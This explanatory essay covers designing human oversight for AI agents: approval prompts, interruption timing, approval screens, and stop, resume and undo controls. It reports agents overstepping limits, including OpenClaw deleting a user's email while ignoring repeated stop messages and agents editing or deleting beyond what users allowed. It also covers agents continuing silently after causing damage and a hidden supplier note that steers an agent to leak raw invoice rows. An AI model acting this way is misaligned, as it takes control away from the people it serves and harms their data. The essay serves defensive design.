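An automatic reviewer can correctly identify what an action does and still misjudge whether the user wanted it. Anthropic examined the actions its classifier had missed and found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to tidy up a set of code changes, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this with revised instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

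A reviewer can also overlook limits implied by the user's earlier decisions. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and counted 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. Auto mode flagged six, and ConLeash flagged 278. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode treated the deletion as an ordinary local file operation.

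The comparison favours ConLeash, since Li and colleagues used their own definition of a boundary, and many of the crossings may have been harmless. Anthropic's current rules block irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session, so a newer version might have caught that deletion. Still, auto mode mainly checks whether an action is dangerous, rather than whether it goes beyond what the user has agreed to. A reviewer that checks one action at a time can also miss a violation spread over several steps.

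Some unwanted actions break no limit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, the October 2026 study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, one developer had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too. Another developer described agents that created extra files and edited the README, the document that introduces a project.

All of this happened within the permissions the developers had given. A sandbox around the workspace or a rule permitting edits there would have allowed it. In auto mode the classifier wouldn't normally have seen the edits, because Claude Code lets the agent edit files in its working folder without review. The first developer could have prevented the problem by giving the agent access to only one project. The second would have needed a limit on what the agent should produce, which is harder to express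 as a list of folders.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. Another interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and took a different approach. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. An agent that finds another route after an automatic block raises the same doubt. The study recommends letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out the whole approach. A user who says "don't read my password file" leaves the agent free to look for the password elsewhere. To prevent that, the user could say "don't do anything that needs my password."

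Wang and colleagues argue that no model can resolve every such case, because the request may lack necessary information. A more capable reviewer would probably guess correctly more often and could learn some preferences from earlier work, but it would have no access to decisions that nobody has recorded.

For the invoice agent, a rule could forbid changes to bank details, and an automatic reviewer could check that each email goes to the supplier named on the invoice. But suppose the clerk agreed by phone to hold back one payment because the goods arrived damaged. The invoice is genuine, the amount is correct and the agent has permission to pay it. Unless the clerk has written the agreement down somewhere the agent can see, the agent can only find out about it by asking the clerk.

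## Asking a person: when to ask and what to show

An agent that processes invoices has to ask a clerk whether the goods arrived damaged if only the clerk knows. But every question interrupts the clerk's other work, and a hurried answer may be wrong. So some questions aren't worth asking, and others are worth asking only at the right time or with the right information on the screen.

### Act, ask or do nothing

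*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats the decision to ask the user as a calculation. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule the meetings mentioned there. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It then created the appointment, asked the user or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected value.

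The same reasoning works for an agent. Suppose an unwanted action loses $500, failing to take a wanted one loses $20, and a question costs $1 of the user's time. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, and the user always answers correctly, the expected losses are:

- Act without asking: (1 − p) × $500
- Ask: $1
- Do nothing: p × $20

The agent should do nothing if p is below 5%, act without asking if p is above 99.8%, and ask if p is in between. The range for asking is narrower when the user is busy. If the question costs $5, the agent should ask only when p is between 25% (5/20) and 99% (1 − 5/500).

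LookOut's users knew whether they wanted an appointment. An approval request often requires the person to find an error, and people miss many of them, so asking prevents only part of the expected loss. When the agent would otherwise go ahead, the rule becomes:

ask if chance of an error × chance the person catches it × loss > cost of asking

The earlier test for a check before an irreversible step also applies to asking a person. Suppose the chance of an error is 1%, an error would lose $500, and asking costs $1. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors saves $4.50 on average, so asking is worthwhile. One who catches 13.6%, like the testers who approved commands in Anthropic's experiment, saves only $0.68. With that reviewer, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above about 1.5%.

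An action can be unsafe even when the request to approve it fails this test. The agent would still lose $5 on average each time it acted. The designer can give the person better information, use an automatic reviewer or take away the agent's permission to act.

Nobody knows these numbers exactly. A team can estimate the error rate for each type of action from its own records, and Horvitz also suggests letting designers or users set the thresholds directly. The rule also leaves out the harmless actions that people refuse, and losing those actions can matter more than the time spent asking.

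Whether a person can give a useful answer depends on what the agent asks. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, separates permission requests from questions about missing information. A clerk can say from memory that a delivery was damaged, but when asked for permission, has to open the invoice to notice that the agent misread the amount. Questions about missing information are therefore often more likely to get a useful answer. They also fit most of the reasons coding agents stop, but they help only if the agent detects that something is missing.

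### Four ways to interrupt

Interrupting someone with a question can do much more harm than just taking up their time. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) recounts an accident in Detroit. Air traffic control interrupted an airline crew during the preflight checklist with new taxiing instructions. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and crashed.

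McFarlane compares four ways of coordinating interruptions. The example is a person who steers a drone while eight software agents look for events that could affect its mission:

- Immediate: an agent interrupts at once, and the operator has to stop steering to deal with it.
- Negotiated: an agent announces that it has something, and the operator decides when to look, or whether to look at all.
- Mediated: another program decides when to let the agents through.
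- Scheduled: the agents can interrupt only at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

In the experiment, 36 people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Simple matching puzzles interrupted them and hid the game while it kept running. The immediate version showed each puzzle as soon as it arrived. The negotiated version announced it with a brief flash and let the player choose when to open it. The mediated version held puzzles back while several people were in the air, and the scheduled version released them every 25 seconds.

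Players did best overall with the negotiated version. They completed the puzzles slightly more promptly with the immediate version, so McFarlane recommends it only where small delays matter.

Unlike the game, which couldn't pause, an agent can usually hold an action until somebody answers. This strengthens the case for negotiated requests, because a late answer delays the work without causing harm. If the agent may already be doing damage, the system should stop it first and ask afterwards, when the question is much less urgent.

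To choose a good moment to respond, a person needs to know what the request is about and when an answer is due. For example, someone on the phone who sees "Payment to Harlow Paper, answer needed by 9 a.m." can decide whether to finish the call first. A badge that shows only the number of waiting requests leaves out both the subject and the deadline.

### Asking between subtasks

Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested whether some moments are better than others for interrupting someone. They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one part ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the points many people agreed on, such as just after someone had corrected a spelling mistake, and that the worst would be in the middle of an action.

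Sixteen other people then edited a document, summarised a video and searched for a publication. A full-screen message interrupted them with a short news item and asked them to choose a title for it. They rated their annoyance 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best, and rated the software 43% more respectful of their work at the best moments. Ratings at random moments fell in between, though annoyance wasn't statistically significantly different from that at the best moments.

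The timing of the interruption did not significantly affect how long the tasks took. Good timing may therefore make people less annoyed without saving them time. That is still useful, because annoyed users can switch approval requests off. Part of the effect on annoyance probably came from the full-screen message, which hid the video people were trying to watch.

An agent can detect when it has finished a subtask, but usually not when its user has finished one. A negotiated request avoids this problem by letting the user choose when to respond.

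*Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000) found that people took longer to deal with messages unrelated to their current task, and longer to get back to work afterward. An agent's question will often be unrelated to what its user is doing, since the user delegated the task in order to do something else. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz also found that people were more likely to forget what they were searching for when a message arrived early in the search than when it arrived late.

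The time people lose to each interruption is a reason to ask several questions at once. If getting back to work takes two minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds, six separate questions take 15 minutes in total, while a batch of six takes five. Some users seem to prefer this too. In a study of 12 people reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), half wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions, and two of them particularly wanted the questions in a single interruption.

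A question shouldn't wait for a batch if much of the later work depends on the answer. The invoice agent should ask at once which currency the company uses for its accounts, but it can save its questions about individual suppliers until it has read everything. Batches should also be short enough that people don't start clicking through them without reading.

### Decisions a person can review during a short wait

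Many agent turns last only a minute or two, which is awkward for the user. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. The participants found it hard to predict how long a wait would last. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, though many found its running log hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work while waiting.

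The researchers built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's window. It lists decisions the agent made because the user's request left them open. For example, an agent building a tool for planning shared meals might choose a formula for how many dishes a group needs. The user can ask about a decision, ignore it or prepare a correction while the agent keeps working.

Sixteen people tried the agent with and without Sidecar, and the median wait was about 75 seconds. They spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's tab with Sidecar and 35% without it. Six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted something else, and stepped in.

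With this extra involvement, the median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and some participants found that new suggestions arrived before they had finished with the last one. An earlier design with cards that appeared and disappeared was too distracting. The sessions were short and the tasks had no real consequences, so the study can't show whether people would keep reading the panel after months of use.

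Showing a decision without waiting for an answer is a useful compromise between asking and acting silently. It suits choices that are easy to change. The invoice agent could show the clerk a list of invoices with no currency that it has treated as US dollars, and carry on drafting ledger entries. It would still need an answer before paying any of them, because the clerk may not have looked at the list.

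### When nobody answers

If a user ignored LookOut's offer of help, it apologised and disappeared. It waited longer before doing so when it was more confident that the user wanted help. Giving up was harmless because LookOut had only offered a service. An agent in the middle of a task may have no equally harmless way to give up.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software that runs an agent, compares three ways to handle an unanswered approval request. The system can refuse the action after a time limit, wait indefinitely, or wait and send one reminder. Refusing after a time limit keeps the work moving, but the system then answers for the person. Waiting avoids this but may stall the work. Under the guide's rule, the system should never answer automatically while it is running.

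The designs differ in how they handle an unanswered request, but none treats silence as approval. *Right to History* (2026) treats an expired request as a refusal. *AutoSwarm* (2026), which coordinates groups of agents, keeps the question open and passes it to a supervisor with the original goal and the available evidence.

Refusing by default is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose the invoice agent notices at 6 p.m. that a payment it scheduled looks wrong, and asks the clerk whether to cancel it. The clerk has gone home until 8:30 the next morning, and the bank will send the money if the clerk doesn't see the request by 9. A better default would be to put the payment on hold, since a late payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one. The request should also include what will happen if the clerk doesn't answer, and when.

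The agent also needs to know whether a person refused or nobody replied, because silence says nothing about what the user wants.

An agent that is waiting for an answer can keep working on tasks that don't depend on it. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the exact action that needs approval, and the agent moves on to other tasks. If somebody approves the action, the system runs the saved version, so the details can't change in the meantime. Before it starts to wait, AutoSwarm checks that the recipient can reply without needing the blocked work.

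*Research-Native by Construction* (2026), which describes a system for scientific agents, adds two precautions. The system saves the work before it asks, so the question can't refer to something that no longer exists. It also records whether anyone is there to answer, so an unattended agent can stop spending money.

A late answer can be risky as well. Someone who approves a request at 8:30 a.m. that was sent the previous afternoon may not know what changed overnight. *Right to History* therefore checks all permissions again after an approval. Each request also needs its own identifier, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends. Otherwise, a click meant for an old request could approve a new one the person has never seen. If the user stops the agent, any open requests should lapse so clicking "allow" later has no effect.

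### When a permitted action breaks the user's rule

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products, 15 of which asked for approval while the agent was working. Such a request usually shows only the next action, which may look harmless even when the earlier steps weren't.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user has an agent check a set of supplier invoices and tells it that the outside auditor may receive only the totals. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

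The agent has permission to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A careful person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. They would recognise the problem only if they knew that the file contains raw rows and remembered that the user asked for totals.

Hossain and colleagues propose a screen that brings these facts together. A monitor behind the screen records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's account. When the agent creates a file, the monitor records which sources the agent used, and it keeps that history if the agent copies or renames the file. It can then warn that the attachment may contain raw rows, even if the agent copied them many steps earlier.

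### Four approval screens

To test the idea, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20, each of which saw a different screen. Every participant answered 12 requests, six that broke the user's instructions and six that were harmless, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | What it showed | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
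|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | The user's instructions and all earlier events in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | The same facts as the full log, organised around the effect of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

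Participants approved fewer than half as many violations with the consequence screen as with the conventional one. They also took twice as long, refused more harmless requests and rated the work as more demanding.

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The full log accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points, and organising the same facts around the consequence accounts for the other 8.3. After adjustment for other differences, the rate of approved violations was 7.9 points lower with the consequence screen than with the log (95% credible interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher), so the consequence screen may be no better at preventing bad approvals. People were about five seconds faster with it, though that estimate was also uncertain.

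The consequence screen did no better than the log when a violation depended on a link across several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either one. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain, and that a small diagram of where the file came from could help.

Half of the requests in the study were violations, far more than most people would see at work. As a rough estimate, if the same rates held for 1,000 requests of which 10 were violations, the consequence screen would stop about three more violations than the conventional screen, refuse about 58 more harmless requests and take nearly five more hours. If each violation costs $500 and an hour costs $60, the consequence screen would be worth using as long as a mistaken refusal costs less than about $22. People would probably catch a smaller share of such rare violations, so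 the limit would be lower.

If the monitor can recognise a violation, why should a person decide? In a separate test without participants, the monitor identified 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless cases. When it also blocked actions, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 runs that contained an attack, down from 52. The agent still completed 100 harmless tasks, down from 104.

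Hossain and colleagues suggest that the monitor should block clear violations and ask a person when evidence is missing. This seems sensible, although the tests used two small models and scripted attacks. The monitor also needs a complete record. It recognised 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when it had the full record, but 64% when part of it was missing.

### Rewriting a poor request

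Hossain and colleagues built the screen on four principles:

1. Repeat the user's original instruction word for word.
2. Show the exact action that will run, and check again if its details change after the review.
3. State the combined effect of this action and the relevant earlier ones.
4. Link each claim to evidence that the person can open, and show where evidence is missing.

Suppose the invoice agent has read a forged invoice with a new account number, and now asks:

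> Update supplier record for Harlow Paper? Allow / Deny

This looks like a routine edit, and the clerk would probably allow it. A request that follows the four principles might look like this:

> **Your instruction:** "Pay the approved invoices. Don't change anyone's bank details without checking with me."
>
> **Action:** Replace Harlow Paper's account ending 4471 with one ending 9028.
>
> **Effect:** The new account number comes from an invoice that arrived by email today. Tomorrow's payment of $8,400, and all later payments to Harlow Paper, would go to this account.
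>
> **Evidence:** Open the invoice. Open the current supplier record. No earlier document contains the new number.
>
> **Without an answer by 5:30 p.m.:** The account stays the same and tomorrow's payment goes on hold.
>
> **Choose:** Keep the old account / Hold payments until I have phoned Harlow Paper / Change the account

The last two parts go beyond the four principles by covering what happens if the clerk doesn't reply and by offering a sensible option besides yes and no. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, four of the 12 people wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. Here, phoning the supplier on a number the company already has is the only option that would settle whether the change is genuine.

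If the agent writes the "Effect" line itself, the forged invoice could influence the wording. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends showing the system's own reason for the request before anything the agent has written. It also discusses limiting what people can do from a phone notification, where there is little room for evidence. One option is to allow one-tap approval only for requests the system hasn't flagged, and to let people refuse but not approve from a locked screen.

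Including this much detail in every request would be excessive. Participants in the experiment took about half a minute to answer a request this detailed, so the longer form makes most sense for the few actions where a mistake would be serious.

### Faster answers and false confidence

A clear display can also make people too sure of a wrong answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on how people check an agent's work in the Magentic-UI prototype.

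In the first, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between designs, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a reasonable plan without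 showing that the agent carried out one step badly.

In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record of the agent's steps. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a click led to the relevant evidence. New participants judged some answers with this display and others with a version of the original.

| | Original display | Checklist linked to the record |
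|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People who found an error found it about 40 seconds sooner, but accuracy hardly changed. Those who missed an error were more confident that the wrong answer was right. With only 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

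The green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers placed them according to the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and overlook errors elsewhere.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, participants' confidence matched their accuracy better with the consequence screen than with the other three screens. One possible reason is that the consequence screen's statements were always correct. The researchers next want to test whether people notice when such a statement is wrong or incomplete. Until someone has tested this, designers should assume that many people won't notice.

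It may help to show what nobody has checked. Participants in the second and third studies valued the list of assumptions, and *Looks Fine to Me* recommends helping people recognise when the evidence in front of them can't support their conclusion. In the invoice example, a tick beside "amount matches invoice" would be worthless if the agent had compared its misread figure of $12,500 with itself. A picture of the printed amount next to the payment would let the clerk see that the invoice is for $1,250.

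## Building stop, resume and undo

A clerk who spots a misread invoice can prevent the payment only if the agent stops when told to. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described an agent that didn't stop when told to. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. The agent started deleting messages even though her instruction, which Willison (2026) quotes from her posts, ended with "don't action until I tell you to."

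Yue was on her phone. Her screenshot of the conversation shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. In a later message to the agent, which appears in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she wrote that she couldn't get it to stop until she had killed all the processes on that machine.

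Press accounts disagree about how much mail she lost. TechBriefly (2026) reported more than 200 emails and Fortune (2026) her entire inbox, but her own posts about the incident give no number. The agent's later message that it had trashed and archived "hundreds" is the closest to a count, but an agent's account of its own work is weak evidence. "Entire inbox" is probably wrong, because one command in the screenshot covered only mail from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Archiving also doesn't delete mail, and people can usually restore trashed mail for some weeks.

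### Why the instruction and the stop both failed

Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Her routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the instruction to wait was lost in the process.

This is plausible, but she hadn't worked out the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and that she told another user she might have missed one. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it said it did. That answer doesn't rule out compaction, because her question repeated the instruction.

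*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 290 reports of agents misusing files, found 28 in which an instruction had dropped out of a long conversation and 38 in which the model ignored an instruction. A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it still can't follow one that is missing from the conversation it receives.

Software should therefore enforce any limit that matters, through a permission or rule kept outside the conversation. An agent that only suggests deletions needs permission to read mail, not to delete it. After the incident, the agent told Yue that it had written the approval rule into its memory, but that rule is still text the model has to read and follow. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* calls for software to restore rules from their source after each summary. Restoring them is worth doing for preferences, but it isn't enough to protect an inbox.

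A stop command also needs a channel that doesn't depend on the model reading it. OpenClaw already recognised some stop phrases in software, and within days of Yue's posts, OpenClaw (2026) added more, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". Her messages had therefore probably reached the model as ordinary text. All three of her commands are now on the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. But the phrase has to be the whole message, so "stop deleting my email" would probably still go to the model. According to the same page, users end a background process by asking the agent to kill it, which again depends on the model.

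A stop button is safer than a list of stop phrases, because nobody has to remember the right words in an emergency. The button should send its command straight to the program that runs the agent. If that program has frozen, the user needs another way to stop the work, such as withdrawing the agent's access to the mail account. People can usually do this from any device, but the designer should test how quickly it takes effect.

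### A stop that leaves work running

Even when the software receives a stop, some of the work may carry on. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. The tests used small fixed programs without an AI model, so any failure came from the framework. Khan set four conditions:

- While a person is considering an approval request, no action that the pause should hold back takes place.
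- A rejected action never takes place.
- Each action takes place at most once, even if the work pauses and resumes.
- Once the system has reported a cancellation or timeout, no further action takes place.

None of the six frameworks met all the conditions that applied to it. Five of them can ask for approval before an action, but in all five the request paused one branch of the work while an action in a parallel branch went ahead. An invoice agent with this fault might ask a clerk about a supplier's new bank details and pay that supplier while the clerk was still reading. In other tests, actions went through after the framework had reported a cancellation.

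When AI models ran the frameworks, actions went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The tasks in that test gave the models a reason to take several actions at once. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made one change at a time and the fault did not show up. A team could therefore use a framework for months without noticing the fault.

One reason cancellation fails is that it is often only a request. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Under its *Tasks*, a tool's server must acknowledge a request to cancel a long task, but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". *Airlock* (2026), which compares the controls in several frameworks, likewise finds that stopping work already under way mostly relies on the running code to stop itself, and that only killing the process forces it to stop.

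Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the framework. When the user presses stop, the gate closes, and any action the agent tries afterwards fails. In Khan's tests, the gate prevented every violation and added about a millisecond to each change. But it works only if no action can bypass it, and it can't recall an action it has already let through.

### From running to stopped

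Suppose the clerk presses stop at 2:40 p.m. The invoice agent has scheduled 80 payments, has just sent the 81st to the bank and has 119 left. A sub-agent (an agent the first one started) is emailing suppliers, and a job set for 5 p.m. will send reminders.

| State | What the system does | What the screen can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Lets permitted actions through | "80 of 200 payments scheduled." |
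| Stopping | Closes the gate, clears the queue, stops the sub-agent and waits for the bank's reply | "Stop requested. Nothing new will start. Waiting to hear about one payment." |
| Stopped | Records what happened to every action that had started | "Stopped at 2:41. 81 payments scheduled, 119 not started. The 5 p.m. reminders are on hold." |
| Resumed | Checks what has changed, then opens the gate | "Working again. 119 payments left." |
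| Ended | Cancels the remaining jobs and removes the agent's access | "Ended. Nothing will restart. The bank will still send 81 payments at 9 a.m. unless you cancel them." |

The screen is most likely to mislead people in the stopping state. A cancellation can arrive after the work has finished, so Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that applications show when someone has requested one. The protocol also lets a program stop tracking a long task as soon as it has requested cancellation. This saves some work, but the program can't truthfully display "stopped" because it doesn't receive the outcome. If the bank doesn't reply, the screen should show that the outcome of one payment is unknown.

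**The action in progress.** The system can drop an action until the tool can no longer take it back, such as when an email has been handed over for delivery. After that, the system can only find out and record the result. It is often best to let a short action finish if interrupting it would leave a file half written. A long or destructive command needs to be killed at once, since waiting for September's file-deleting script to finish would not have saved any files.

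*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* says the system should log each action with outside effects before running it. If the process dies, the log shows which actions may have taken place. *Agentao* (2026) describes another program for running agents, which records an ending for every action that starts, including cancelled ones. The program also tells the model not to attempt a cancelled action by another route.

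**Queued jobs.** The system should clear the queue before it stops the current job, because stopping the job first can let the next one start. OpenClaw's *Command queue* gives this reason for cancelling waiting messages first.

**Sub-agents.** Stopping an agent should also stop every sub-agent it started, but some controls stop only part of the work. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that typing "/stop" in the chat cancels active sub-agents, while one of the cancel commands available to other programs doesn't. If some sub-agents keep running, OpenClaw reports an error with the number it stopped and the number it couldn't. Claude Code has one shortcut for cancelling the current response and another for killing background sub-agents, so someone who knows only the first may think that everything has stopped. The most visible stop control should stop all of the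 work, and narrower controls can sit beside it.

Turning off the computer may only postpone the work. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Cowork skipped a scheduled task if the computer was asleep, then ran it automatically when the computer woke, according to product text that Willison (2026) quotes. OpenClaw now resumes recently interrupted sub-agents after a restart, even if somebody killed the process. Cloudflare has a command that stops a sub-agent immediately, but the sub-agent restarts the next time the program calls it.

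Automatic recovery is useful after a power cut, but it would alarm someone who had just killed the process to protect their email. The system should therefore record that the user stopped it, keep that record where it will survive a restart, and check for it before resuming anything.

Getting all this right is hard even for people who have written down the rules. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* includes the rule that no new tool or model request starts after a stop, but its author's program failed the paper's checklist item for that rule.

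### Pausing, redirecting, taking over and ending

People may press stop to get time to think, change the direction of the work, take it over or end it, and the system needs to behave differently in each case.

A pause keeps the task and its place. The agent starts nothing new and its scheduled jobs wait, but outside systems keep running. For example, a bank will still send payments scheduled for 9 a.m., so a pause screen should list any deadlines that will pass in the meantime.

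Redirecting gives the agent new information while it works. By default, OpenClaw waits for the agent's current tool calls to finish and then passes the user's message to the model. Another setting aborts the run and starts again from the newest message. The default suits a request such as "use the shorter email template", but not "that's the wrong folder", because the agent may finish emptying the folder before the model gets the message.

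When a person takes over part of the work, the agent has to lose write access to that part, or both may pay the same supplier. The screen should show who controls what, since a clerk might take over one supplier while the agent carries on with the others. It should also offer a clear way to hand control back, because people can forget to do so, as the truck drivers forgot to switch their distance braking back on.

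Ending closes the task for good. The system cancels queued and scheduled work, stops the sub-agents and withdraws the agent's access.

A main stop button that pauses everything is a good default, because the user can decide what to do next while nothing is running. Someone who presses it by mistake loses a minute or two, whereas a button that ended the task could also lose the agent's place in it.

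### Changing the request midway

Redirecting an agent also depends on how well the model fits a new instruction into half-finished work. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 web tasks such as online shopping and managing code projects. The agent first received an incomplete or incorrect request. A second message, sent after 60% of the number of actions the agent had taken in an earlier run, added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition.

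After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks, the best result among six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 38%, while three models with downloadable weights completed between 23% and 30%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message.

The results also include runs in which the agent never received the addition. Opus 4.5 completed 22 of the 165 tasks (13%) in those runs, compared with 91 when it received the addition. Only one of the 22 failed when the message arrived, so interrupting the model rarely spoiled a task it would otherwise have completed. Corrections mattered even more, because most models almost never succeeded without them. Withdrawing a condition mainly helped agents finish sooner.

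Some of the 45% of tasks that failed may have been too hard even without interruptions, so measuring the effect of interruptions would require a comparison with agents that had the complete request from the start. All six models also date from 2025, and current models probably do better.

The messages were easier to handle than many real ones because they supplied information without making earlier work invalid. A person who corrects an agent may also need it to undo something. If the clerk says that all amounts are in euros, the agent has to revisit the payments it has already scheduled, as well as use euros for the rest. A sensible precaution is to have the agent restate the new request and list the finished steps it affects before it continues.

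### Resuming without repeating

Resuming can also do damage. Some frameworks restart an interrupted step from its beginning, and Khan found that an action taken before the pause could then happen twice. According to *Airlock*, replaying one task in CrewAI, another agent framework, runs every later task again. This only wastes time if the agent is writing a report, but it could make the invoice agent pay suppliers twice.

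Each payment therefore needs its own reference number, which stays the same if the agent tries again. The gate or the bank can then refuse a duplicate. If the agent sent a payment but never received a reply, the system should look up the payment's status before doing anything else, because a missing reply doesn't mean the payment failed.

Before it continues, the agent also needs to find out what changed during the pause. Suppliers may have replied, and the clerk may have changed some records by hand. The agent should check the bank's list and the ledger again, because its conversation history describes how things stood before the pause and may have been shortened since.

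The system should also recheck old approvals before acting on them. If the clerk approved an email asking for a missing order number and the supplier has since sent the number, the email is no longer needed. Asking for every approval again would encourage the clerk to click through them without reading, so the system should cancel only approvals whose facts have changed or that have passed a set time limit.

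A short summary can bring all this together before the agent restarts:

> **Paused:** 2:41 to 3:30 p.m.
>
> **Already done:** 81 payments scheduled. The bank's list shows the same 81.
>
> **Changed during the pause:** You corrected invoice 52 from $12,500 to $1,250 and paid Dalby Print yourself.
>
> **Next:** Schedule the other 118 payments, leaving out Dalby Print.
>
> **Approvals that no longer apply:** 3 emails to suppliers who have since replied.
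>
> **Choose:** Resume / Change something / End the task

The system should build the first three parts from its records and the bank's data so that a mistake in the agent's account can't carry over into the summary.

### Snapshots

Stopping the software prevents further harm but doesn't repair damage already done. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 207 described actual damage or demonstrated an attack. Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to post about disasters than about small mistakes they quickly undid, so permanent loss is probably less common in ordinary use.

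Undo has to work without the agent's help, because the agent often doesn't report problems. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

A snapshot is a copy of the data saved at one moment. A company could take a snapshot of its ledger at 2 p.m., before an invoice agent starts. But restoring it at 5 p.m. would erase everything employees had entered since 2 p.m., along with the agent's entries. If the system labels each entry with the run that made it, a clerk can reverse only the agent's entries.

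A snapshot also has to cover the right data and be stored where the agent can't damage it. Programmers often rely on Git, but it tracks only selected files inside a project, and 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can damage, as one did in the September deletion. The copy also has to be recent, unlike the one PocketOS first restored.

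### Staging

Staging keeps the agent's changes in a holding area until a person accepts them. The file-damage study proposes a filesystem called YoloFS that does this. The agent sees the files as if its changes had been applied, but only the user can commit those changes to the original files. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if it notices something wrong.

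The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it treated the damage as part of the task, but the user could still reject the changes.

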